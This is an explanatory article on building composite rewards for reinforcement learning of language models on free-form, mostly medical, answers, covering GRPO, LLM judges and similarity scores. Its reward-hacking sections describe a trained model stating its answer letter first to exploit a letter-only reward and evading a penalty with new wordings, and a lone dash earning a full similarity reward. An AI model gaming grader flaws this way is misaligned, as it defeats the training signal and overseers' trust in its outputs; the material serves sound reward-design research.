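# Composite rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended answers

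## Why do free-form answers need a different training reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it late in building a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. It works best when a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or code that can be run against tests. Many useful questions have no such check. For example, when a doctor asks what a scan shows, the answer is a phrase or a sentence, and a correct one can be worded in dozens of ways.

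*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, applies the general theory of reinforcement learning by treating the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A *sampled answer* is a response drawn from those probabilities, and the *reward* is a single number attached to that answer. In a *training step*, the software takes a batch of questions, samples answers from the policy, computes their rewards and adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded answers become slightly more probable and poorly rewarded ones less. In the training discussed here, the model gets no worked solution to copy. The reward is its only guide to what a good answer looks like, so training carries any mistake in the reward into the policy.

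### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the policy usually earns on the same question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline. For answer i in a group with rewards r, the *advantage* is

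A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

A positive advantage marks an answer that beat its group, and training makes every token (word or word fragment) of it more probable. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. Suppose the policy answers one question eight times and a grader pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups gives:

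| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

A rare success counts heavily, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. The standard deviation of such a group is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The same paper notes that the result also depends on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation would change the +1.73 above to +1.62. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation also gives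 extra weight to questions whose answers vary little in correctness, which are the very easy and very hard ones.

Group sizes differ widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while *MedVLThinker* (2025), which trained models on medical text and images, sampled eight.

Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too fast or too far. A clipping rule takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The *KL penalty* subtracts from GRPO's objective a multiple, β, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that when the reward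 is imperfect, the policy may drift away from its starting point and exploit the reward's weaknesses. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves the penalty out.

### Rewards that a fixed program can compute

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, but it became famous through a run that used very simple ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without human demonstrations. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared the box with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The model also earned a format reward of equal weight for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags. With 16 sampled answers per question, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school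 students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Rewards computed by a fixed rule or program are called *verifiable rewards*. DeepSeek used them instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. It still used neural reward models for general requests, where no rule was available.

Medicine has few problems with numeric answers to check but many exam questions, so the *multiple-choice reward* became the usual substitute. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, with three billion parameters, on 10,178 questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. One describes a woman 22 weeks pregnant with burning on urination, and offers five drugs and "None of the above"; the correct answer is E, nitrofurantoin. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong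 one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Trained with PPO on these labels alone, the model roughly matched ordinary supervised training on the same kind of question and beat it by about eight percentage points on a health test from another source. *InfiMed2* (2026) still uses this approach, training on medical questions with a reward that weights format to accuracy at 1 to 9.

### Guessing, eliminating and the missing options

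A letter is easy to check because there are so few of them, and that is also the weakness. With four options a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, with ten options a tenth. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward *spurious* when the right letter follows from bad reasoning, and they model the chance of the right letter, given bad reasoning, as

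(1 − λ)·s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the model's tendency to pick the correct option anyway, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, four options give 0.425, and ten options lower this only to 0.35. Most of the leak comes from weak wrong options, and adding more of them does little to reduce it.

Their experiments support this. They reduced questions to two options, one correct and one wrong, and trained with either the most tempting wrong option or the least tempting. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.2% accuracy with the most tempting options and 49.4% with the least tempting, while Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% and 39.9%. So a question can still train a model even when a guess is right half the time, if the wrong option is tempting enough. This is a fair argument against removing the options, since expert-written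 wrong answers reflect real confusions that a rewritten question loses. Rewriting can also change a question's meaning.

Some developers still convert multiple-choice questions to open ones. For *Lingshu* (2025), a medical vision-language model, developers did this with questions whose answers were a word or a phrase, to make them harder. A simpler reason, which applies even when the wrong options are improved, is that clinicians ask questions without providing a list of answers. Zhang and colleagues concede that multiple choice is a synthetic setting that does not fully represent open-text answers, reports or conversations. Without the options, however, the reward can no longer be based on matching the correct letter.

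### Why matching the text fails

Comparing the policy's words with a stored correct answer, the *reference answer*, is an unreliable replacement, even in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on model answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, a rule may not treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms. *TinyV* (2025) traced false rejections mainly to natural language in the model's answer or the reference answer.

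Free-form answers are written in natural language, so a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". A typical rule accepts "No" but gives "Quantum physics is not deterministic" zero reward, the same as the wrong answer "Yes". A 0/1 rule also can't give partial credit to an answer that is partly right.

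Under GRPO, falsely rejecting a correct answer can make the policy less likely to produce it. If the rule recognises only one of the two correct answers in the group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The other, equally correct, gets −0.38 instead of +1.73. Over many questions, the policy learns the reference's phrasing along with its content.

Counting shared words is less strict than requiring an exact match, but it can still give a correct answer no credit. *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards* (Qiu, Ting and colleagues, 2025) used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the paper's example, a patient has heart failure, diabetes, an altered mental state and a blood glucose of 500 mg/dL, and the question asks for the first step in management. The reference answer is "IV NS", clinical shorthand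 for intravenous normal saline. The answer "Administer intravenous normal saline" means the same but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 out of 6.

Qiu and colleagues also imagine a model answering "Start IV dextrose-containing fluids". Dextrose is sugar, and this patient's blood sugar is already dangerously high. But the answer shares the word "IV" with the reference, so the formula gives it 1 out of 5, or 0.2. If the group contained only this answer and the saline one, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.1. The dextrose answer would get an advantage of +1 and the saline answer −1, the same as if a grader had marked the first correct and the second wrong. Because GRPO rescales rewards within every group, a small difference in the wrong direction can do as much damage as a large one.

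One bad grade does not ruin a training run. Qiu and colleagues' model still gave the saline answer after training on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions. But the example shows that a reward for free text has to compare meanings, which no fixed rule does reliably. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up several imperfect signals, including a language model's judgment of whether the answer is correct.

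### Short answers with a reference, long answers without one

"Free-form" covers two different problems. The first is grading a short answer, such as "IV NS", against a reference. The correct answer is already known, so the grader only has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing in the context of the question. This is hard to do with a string-matching rule, but much easier than answering the question.

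Advice to a worried patient or a several-turn consultation usually has no reference answer. Two good replies may share hardly any content, and an accurate reply can still be unsuitable for the reader, so scoring requires first deciding what makes an answer good. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model trained on comparisons to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. Radiology reports fall between short factual answers and open-ended advice, since a radiologist's own report can serve as a reference, but a single yes-or-no score captures little about a page of findings. Results on short answers do not necessarily carry over to longer ones. Qiu and colleagues trained their models on questions with brief factual answers, and they name the mismatch with doctor–patient dialogues as the likely reason some of the models did worse on those dialogues.

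### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

All of these rewards are proxies for a quality that nobody can compute directly. Reward hacking and over-optimisation are two terms for what goes wrong when training pushes hard on a proxy, and they are worth distinguishing. The literature often blurs them. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking.

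*Reward hacking* is earning reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. In a mild case, Zhang and colleagues' model began partway through training to open its reasoning with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterwards. The reward checked only the letter and the format, so this shortcut did not lower it. When the researchers tried to penalise the shortcut, the model found other wordings that revealed the answer early.

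*Over-optimisation* describes a whole training run: the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen this happen before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure it carefully. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the small ones. True reward rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve under reinforcement learning fitted

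R = d(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in GRPO). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond that point, further training makes the policy worse while the small model's score goes on climbing.

Reward exploitation and stalled quality can occur separately. Zhang and colleagues' model kept using its shortcut in some answers but still outperformed supervised training on the outside test. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that quality can also stall solely because the reward carries too little information. In their model, a reward learned from M comparisons supports a gain that grows with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, but only until the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of M. Moving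 further brings no further gain, even if no answer exploits a flaw. The two problems can also occur together. When DeepSeek's researchers trained against their helpfulness reward model, they saw the reward rise as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, which they attributed to biases in the reward model.

The KL penalty is a weaker defence against reward hacking than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Finding a proxy that can't be hacked is not realistic either. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove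 that, when every possible randomised policy is allowed, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Verifiable rewards are also vulnerable, since a rule that checks the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. Free-text rewards are more vulnerable still, because a grader that accepts "Administer intravenous normal saline" for "IV NS" has to tolerate differences in wording, and will therefore accept some wrong answers.

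## How is a composite reward built, and what does each term check?

A composite reward is a weighted sum. Several terms each score an output, and fixed weights decide how much each score can add to the total. For MediX-R1, Mullappilly and colleagues use four terms:

r = w_fmt·R_format + w_llm·R_llm + w_emb·R_embed + w_mod·R_modality.

The *judge reward* (R_llm) is a language model's judgment of whether the answer is correct. The *similarity reward* (R_embed) measures how close the answer is to the reference answer. The *format reward* checks that the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags, and the *modality reward* checks that the output names the right type of image, such as X-ray or CT. Each term is either 0 or 1 and the weights add up to 1, so an output that passes every check gets a total reward of 1. The paper includes the code for all four terms, which differs in a few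 places from the description in the text.

### The training data and the required output

MediX-R1 starts from an existing vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, without a supervised stage. The 51,335 training questions come from four public collections: 25,000 from PMC-VQA, 19,623 from PathVQA, 4,919 from SLAKE and 1,793 from RadVQA. Each question has a short reference answer and one of 16 tags for the image type.

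The questions are spread very unevenly across image types. Microscopy accounts for 16,399 questions, almost a third. Microscopy, clinical photographs, CT, MRI and X-ray together make up 88% of the data, while mammography has only 106 questions. Two of the 16 tags, "graphics" and "other", aren't imaging techniques.

The training prompt requires the image tag first, then reasoning inside one pair of tags, then a short final answer inside another. The policy answers each question five times. With 512 questions per training step and 200 steps, the reward code must score about 512,000 outputs in a run of about 25 hours on eight GPUs. That is too many for people to grade, and it favours a small, fast judge.

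### The judge reward

The judge is Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. The reward code extracts the text between the answer tags and uses the judge to check whether it agrees with the reference answer, scoring YES as 1 and NO as 0. This gives the policy no partial credit for a vague answer, but it also means that every mistake by the judge shifts the score by a full point.

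The printed function gives the judge the policy's answer and the reference answer, but not the question. This is often harmless, but some answers make sense only alongside their question. For example, one question in the paper is whether the heart in a chest X-ray looks smaller or larger than it would in an AP view, where the beam passes from front to back and magnifies the heart more. The reference answer is "smaller". A policy that replied "It would look larger on an AP film" would be right, but a judge that saw only that reply and "smaller" could easily reject it. The larger Qwen3-14B judge, which scores the finished model on benchmarks, does receive the question.

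Before calling the judge, the code removes full stops from both ends of the answer and runs two tests. It first gives a reward of 0 to any answer that is empty or one character long, then a reward of 1 to any remaining answer that is identical to the reference. So if the reference for a question about the number of visible lesions is "3", the answer "3" gets 0. To be rewarded, the policy would have to write "three" or "3 lesions", and the judge would have to accept it.

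According to Mullappilly and colleagues, training grades only the text in the answer block. But if missing tags prevent the code from finding a complete answer block, it passes on the entire output for grading, including the reasoning. A long discussion that mentions the right diagnosis among several others could then get a YES.

### The similarity reward

The similarity reward uses an embedding model, MedEmbed-large, which turns a piece of medical text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b,

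cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. MediX-R1 pays the similarity reward when the cosine between the answer and the reference reaches 0.8, and nothing below that.

The embedding-similarity term backs up the judge. Medicine has many names for the same thing, and a small judge may reject a correct answer because it uses an unfamiliar one. If the embedding model places the two names close together, the answer still receives part of the reward. However, a wrong answer can also have a high cosine similarity to the right one because its wording and subject are similar. Good and bad answers can have such similar scores that no threshold separates them well.

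The threshold discards detail, since cosines of 0.79 and 0.20 both score 0, but it also stops GRPO from ranking correct answers by how closely they copy the reference, as long as they all pass 0.8.

Mullappilly and colleagues found that meaningless answers could also earn the similarity reward. The answer "-" earned it in full against the reference "Renal artery". The safeguards they list in response are to withhold the similarity reward from answers that are very short or mostly punctuation, remove punctuation before the comparison, and calibrate the threshold. The function printed in the paper includes the length test, which catches a single hyphen. But it doesn't check how much of the answer is punctuation, and the only punctuation it removes is full stops at the ends. An answer of two hyphens would therefore still reach the embedding model.

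### The format and modality rewards

The format reward is a pattern match. The code finds the tag that opens the reasoning and checks that everything from there to the end of the output consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. An output with a sentence after the answer block gets no format reward, but an empty reasoning block is allowed. The pattern also accepts two answer blocks in a row, in which case the judge and similarity terms use the first one.

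This term lets the other terms locate the answer. The developers also credit it with making the model's reasoning open to inspection, but it can do so only in a limited sense. The reward checks that a reasoning section exists, but no term evaluates the content of a properly tagged one, so good reasoning raises the reward only by making a right answer more likely.

The modality reward compares the policy's image tag with the stored one, ignoring case. The paper's main text requires the tag to appear before the end of the reasoning block, which would allow it inside the reasoning. The code is stricter and, like the training prompt, requires the tag before the reasoning begins, with no other text beside it. An output that opens with "This is an X-ray" instead of the tag gets no modality reward. An output that lacks the opening reasoning tag gets neither the format reward nor the modality reward.

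Mullappilly and colleagues added this term to discourage the model from, for example, describing CT findings when the image is an X-ray. It is the only one of the three content terms that a fixed rule can check exactly. But it checks only the tag, so a model can output the right one and still describe the image badly. A policy that always guessed microscopy would be right on about a third of the training questions.

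### How the developers chose the weights

The weights came from a few trial runs. Mullappilly and colleagues fixed the format weight at 0.10 in every experiment and shared out the remaining 0.90. Leaving the modality reward aside at first, they tried three splits between the judge and the similarity reward:

| Judge weight | Similarity weight | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.582 |
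| 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.589 |
| 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.579 |

The best and worst splits differ by only 0.010. Scoring the same benchmark answers with a different model, without repeating the training, changed results by up to 0.005, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. The developers interpret the results as showing low sensitivity to the split. They chose the middle row because it scored slightly higher and favoured the stricter of the two terms, and they note that they lacked the computing power for a full search.

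They then gave the modality reward 5% of the 0.90, or 0.045. The final weights are 0.5175 for the judge, 0.3375 for similarity, 0.10 for format and 0.045 for modality. The paper describes this step as renormalising the other weights, but keeping the 6-to-4 ratio between judge and similarity would give 0.513 and 0.342. The published numbers come from subtracting 0.0225 from each of their previous weights. The discrepancy is harmless because both versions rank every possible combination of passes and failures in the same order.

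The split does affect one part of that order. The judge's weight of 0.5175 is more than the other three weights combined (0.4825), so an output that satisfies only the judge scores higher than one that satisfies only the other three terms. With equal weights, the second output would score higher.

### Five answers to one question

An example shows how these weights affect the advantages that GRPO computes from the rewards. One question in the paper asks what the dark blue colour represents in a laser image of blood flow. The reference answer is "Low perfusion", meaning that little blood reaches the tissue. The paper quotes "Low blood flow or less perfusion" as an answer that the benchmark judge accepted. The other answers in the group below are invented, as are all the cosines. Every output has the right image tag.

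| Answer | Judge | Cosine | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low perfusion" | yes | 1.00 | correct | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| "Low blood flow or less perfusion" | yes | 0.74 | correct | 0.6625 | +0.08 |
| "High perfusion" | no | 0.88 | correct | 0.4825 | −0.51 |
| "Oxygen level" | no | 0.45 | correct | 0.145 | −1.61 |
| "Low perfusion", plus a sentence after the answer block | yes | 1.00 | broken | 0.90 | +0.86 |

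The mean reward is 0.638, and the standard deviation (dividing by five) is 0.306. The answer with the broken format loses a little reward but still has a strong positive advantage, so training mostly reinforces it.

"Low blood flow or less perfusion" is as correct as the reference, but training hardly reinforces it. With only the judge and format rewards, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, this answer would get +0.89. The similarity reward is meant to protect unusual wordings, but it puts this one at a disadvantage. It helps when the embedding model accepts a correct paraphrase that the judge rejects. If only the judge accepts a paraphrase, that answer scores lower than ones that repeat the reference.

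The answer "High perfusion" shows why the judge is necessary. It states the opposite of the truth, but shares a word and a subject with the reference. If the judge's weight of 0.9 went to similarity instead, this answer would get +0.89, exactly as much as the correct one. In the composite, it gets −0.51 because the judge rejects it. Even so, training discourages this answer much less than it discourages the irrelevant "Oxygen level".

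All of this depends on the judge being right. If it mistakenly accepted "High perfusion", that answer would earn 1.00 and an advantage of +0.80, the same as the correct "Low perfusion". The mean would rise, and the correct paraphrase's advantage would drop to −0.24. An answer's advantage also depends on the rest of its group. On a hard question where the judge rejects all five answers, a wrong answer that resembles the reference can have the highest reward in the group, and training will make it more likely.

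The reward is a single number per output, so developers can also use it with training algorithms other than GRPO. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the MediX-R1 team works, lists DAPO and GSPO alongside GRPO in its article *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor*. Both are later variants of GRPO that also compare answers within a group. DAPO lets training raise the probability of unlikely but good tokens further, and GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token.

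### How other systems combine the same parts

Other developers have combined similar parts differently, mainly because their questions have different kinds of answers. *OpenREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving model that plans a car's path and answers questions such as "Why are you decelerating?" *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered patients' questions in Chinese, where a good reply gives a diagnosis and advice. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range, with 600,000 questions from 59 datasets that run from charts and geometry to image captions.

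| | MediX-R1 | OpenREAD | EAPO | Vero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
| What the judge grades | the answer | the answer | the reasoning | the answer, for open-ended tasks only |
| Judge's scale | yes or no | 0 to 1, then cut at 0.5 | four marks out of 100, averaged | 1 to 10, rescaled to 0 to 1 |
| Similarity | cosine, cut at 0.8 | cosine, no cut | character overlap and a relevance score | none |
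| Other terms | format, image type | format, planned path | format | format, length penalty |
| Weights | 0.5175 judge, 0.3375 similarity, 0.10 format, 0.045 image type | 0.9 judge, 0.1 similarity; format and path added in full | no values given | 0.8 accuracy, 0.2 format; penalty added in full |

OpenREAD's judge is similar to MediX-R1's. Its prompt asks for a score from 0 (the answer contradicts the reference) to 1 (the answer matches it). The code then converts scores above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. This removes the distinction between a doubtful match and a confident one, but it also keeps small variations in the judge's score out of the advantages.

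Captions and creative writing are rarely just right or wrong, so Vero scores them on a scale from 1 to 10. Its judge compares the answer with a reference if there is one, accepts other valid answers, and also considers naturalness, relevance and level of detail. The judge never receives the image, so it has to rely on the reference for what the picture shows. Vero converts a score s to (s − 1)/9, so a 7 becomes 0.67.

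Group-based training can turn a small difference in grades into a large penalty. Vero's policy answers each question eight times. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7, and nothing else differs, the 7 receives an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer receives when the other seven are right. The judge's output also involves some random sampling, so the missing point may have nothing to do with the answer.

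EAPO's judge scores the policy's reasoning, given the patient's question and the reference answer, and is instructed not to assess the final reply. Logical coherence counts for 35% of the score, medical accuracy for 30%, consideration of alternative diagnoses for 20%, and depth and organisation for 15%. Reasoning with marks of 80, 70, 50 and 60 on these criteria would score 28 + 21 + 10 + 9 = 68 out of 100. EAPO therefore grades the reasoning, which MediX-R1 never does, but it doesn't check whether the advice the patient reads is correct.

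The reward checks that advice with two similarity measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in the reply and the reference, allowing gaps, and combines the fractions of the two texts that the sequence makes up. If a 40-character reply and a 20-character reference share a 15-character sequence, the fractions are 0.375 and 0.75, and the combined score (twice their product divided by their sum) is 0.5. The second measure is the score from a reranker, a model of the kind that search engines use to order results by relevance, with the reference as the search query and the reply as the document. Neither measure is designed to detect a wrong dose or a missing "not". Zeng and colleagues wrote a separate judge prompt for assessing replies, which weights factual accuracy at 30% and clinical safety at 25%, but the training reward doesn't include it.

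In OpenREAD, the similarity reward exists mainly to keep answers short. For a question about whether an obstacle was blocking the way, the reference answer was "The bus ahead of me." The untrained model wrote several paragraphs, gave the route numbers of two buses, and concluded that there was no obstacle. Training with the judge alone left answers wordy, because a judge can accept a correct answer of any length. Cosine similarity to the reference tends to fall as an answer adds material that the reference lacks, so Zhang and colleagues included it at a weight of 0.1. They kept the weight low because similarity misses contradictions. For example, "I should accelerate" and "I should decelerate" had a similarity of 0.6.

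The similarity term can have a large effect even with a weight of 0.1. OpenREAD samples four answers per question. Suppose the judge accepts all four, the format is correct throughout, and the cosines are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The judge's contribution is then the same for every answer, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1, leaving advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Among correct answers, similarity alone decides which ones training reinforces. This penalizes wordy answers, as the designers intended, but it would also penalize a short answer that happens to use different words from the reference.

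Vero uses no similarity reward because it sends each question to one of ten accuracy checks. It compares letters for multiple-choice questions, uses a mathematical parser for numerical ones, and measures how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one for questions about an object's location. The judge scores captions and other open-ended answers. For some instructions, half the score comes from the judge and half from a program that checks requirements such as a length limit or a required keyword. Sarch and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single checker designed for mathematics. On captioning and instruction-following, the starting model scored 64.8. Training with the mathematics checker lowered the score to 34.3, while training with separate checks raised it to 70.6.

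This arrangement avoids the kind of question that MediX-R1 was built for. Outside captioning and instruction-following, Vero removes training questions whose answers must be compared by meaning, such as one with the reference answer "Isosceles triangle", which a simple text match can't check reliably. This makes the remaining rewards more trustworthy, but the policy gets little practice at the short, freely worded answers that a doctor's question about a scan calls for.

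The format reward also varies in strictness and size. Vero gives it a weight of 0.2, requires a non-empty reasoning section, and halves the reward when an answer that should be in a box has no box or more than one. OpenREAD adds the format reward without a weight. If it is 1 for a correct format, as is usual for such terms, it counts as much as the judge and similarity rewards together. This probably matters less than it seems, because the OpenREAD policy first learns the format from thousands of worked examples. Once all four answers are correctly formatted, the term adds the same amount to each and does not affect the advantages.

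OpenREAD's path reward can reach 3 for a perfect path, while an explanation can earn at most 1 from the judge and similarity terms. GRPO compares a path only with other paths for the same scene, so the higher maximum doesn't make driving three times as important. A term's size matters only relative to the other terms that vary within the same group.

Vero's length penalty is large by this standard. It starts 2,048 tokens before the maximum length and grows steadily from 0 to −1. A correct, well-formatted answer that ends halfway through this zone scores 0.5 instead of 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0, the same as a short answer that is wrong and badly formatted.

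## How well does a similarity score stand in for correctness?

A similarity reward takes little compute and always gives the same two texts the same score. It can also reward a wrong answer that resembles the reference, and how often this happens depends on the calculation. The simplest methods count shared words, and more elaborate ones compare vectors from a language model.

### Counting shared words

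Besides the Jaccard similarity that Qiu and colleagues used, two measures of word overlap are common. BLEU-1, from machine translation, is the fraction (P) of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Very short answers could score too well this way, so when the answer has fewer words (c) than the reference (r), BLEU-1 multiplies P by exp(1 − r/c). ROUGE-1, from summarisation research, was originally the fraction (R) of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Many implementations now combine the two fractions into 2PR/(P + R), as ROUGE-L does. The invented examples below use this version of ROUGE-1.

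| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Jaccard | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left lower lobe | right lower lobe | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| left lower lobe | lower lobe of the left lung | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| no pleural effusion | pleural effusion | no | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| no pleural effusion | no fluid around the lungs | yes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 cm mass | 8 cm mass | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
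| 3 cm mass | mass measuring 30 mm | yes | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

On every measure, the wrong answer scores at least as high as the correct one, because it matches the reference except for the single word that gives the side of the body, the negation or the size. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in AI agent systems, reports that reversing a statement usually takes one added or swapped word, while restating it faithfully means replacing most of the words. In the paper's data, reversed statements had an average Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.715, compared with about 0.062 for faithful restatements.

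Word counting does better when the reference is one word, such as "yes" or "CT", because it then works much like an exact match.

### Matching words by meaning

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. It uses a BERT-type language model to turn each token in the answer and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each answer token, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any reference token, then averages these values to get P. Doing the same for each reference token gives R, and the final score is again 2PR/(P + R).

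Suppose the reference is "renal artery". If "kidney" and "renal" have a cosine of 0.85 and "artery" matches itself at 1.00, then "kidney artery" scores about 0.93, whereas word counting would treat "kidney" as a miss. But if "vein" and "artery" have a cosine of 0.90, "renal vein" scores 0.95, higher than the correct answer. These cosines are invented and ignore the effect of context, but real scores can have the same problem because the model learns its vectors from the words that surround each token, and "artery" and "vein", "left" and "right", or "3" and "8" appear among much the same words.

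### One vector for the whole answer

A sentence-embedding model, such as the one behind MediX-R1's similarity reward, turns each text into a single vector. This handles reordered or reworded phrases better, but changing one word may barely move the vector. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which contradict each other but have a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that this kind of similarity mostly reflects the topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" score as similar.

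Negation can even raise the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well", and finds a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98.

In one small test in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, with eight texts of each kind, cosine similarity ranked every text that reversed the original's meaning above every text that preserved it. According to the paper, such tests exaggerate the problem because the reversed texts also share more words with the original, so the result doesn't show that embeddings can't represent negation at all. A fair test needs texts with the same meaning and texts with the opposite meaning, each at both high and low word overlap. The harm to a training reward is similar whether the errors come from word overlap or from poor representation of negation,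 since a policy's wrong answers often share words with the reference. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that further training on synthetic contrasting sentences improved an embedding model's performance on negation tests and left its performance on general tests comparable.

Embedding models can also fail on meaningless text. In MediX-R1, a single dash earned the full similarity reward when the reference answer was "Renal artery". Embedding models are trained on meaningful text, and that training doesn't determine where a lone punctuation mark should sit in the embedding space.

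Mullappilly and colleagues list the composite reward among their defences against this exploit, but the added terms give limited protection. Suppose the judge rejects all five answers in a group, every answer has the right tags, and only the dash passes the similarity test. With similarity as the only content term, the dash earns 1.0 and the others 0.1. With MediX-R1's full set of weights, the dash earns 0.4825 and the others 0.145. GRPO gives the dash an advantage of +2.0 in both cases because it rescales rewards within the group. If one of the other answers were fully correct, the dash would still get about +0.30 under the full weights. Refusing the similarity reward to very short answers is a more effective safeguard here than combining rewards.

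### MedCCO's mixture of overlap and BERTScore

Other developers combine several similarity measures in the hope that their errors differ. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe MedCCO, a medical vision-language model that learns from questions with fixed answers before moving to open ones. Its reward for an open answer is

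R_open = ½λ(BLEU-1 + ROUGE-1) + (1 − λ)·BERTScore,

with λ = 0.7. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 therefore count for 0.35 each and BERTScore for 0.30. The total reward is 0.8 times this score plus 0.2 for the correct format. Rui and colleagues chose word overlap because the reference answers are short, about five tokens on average.

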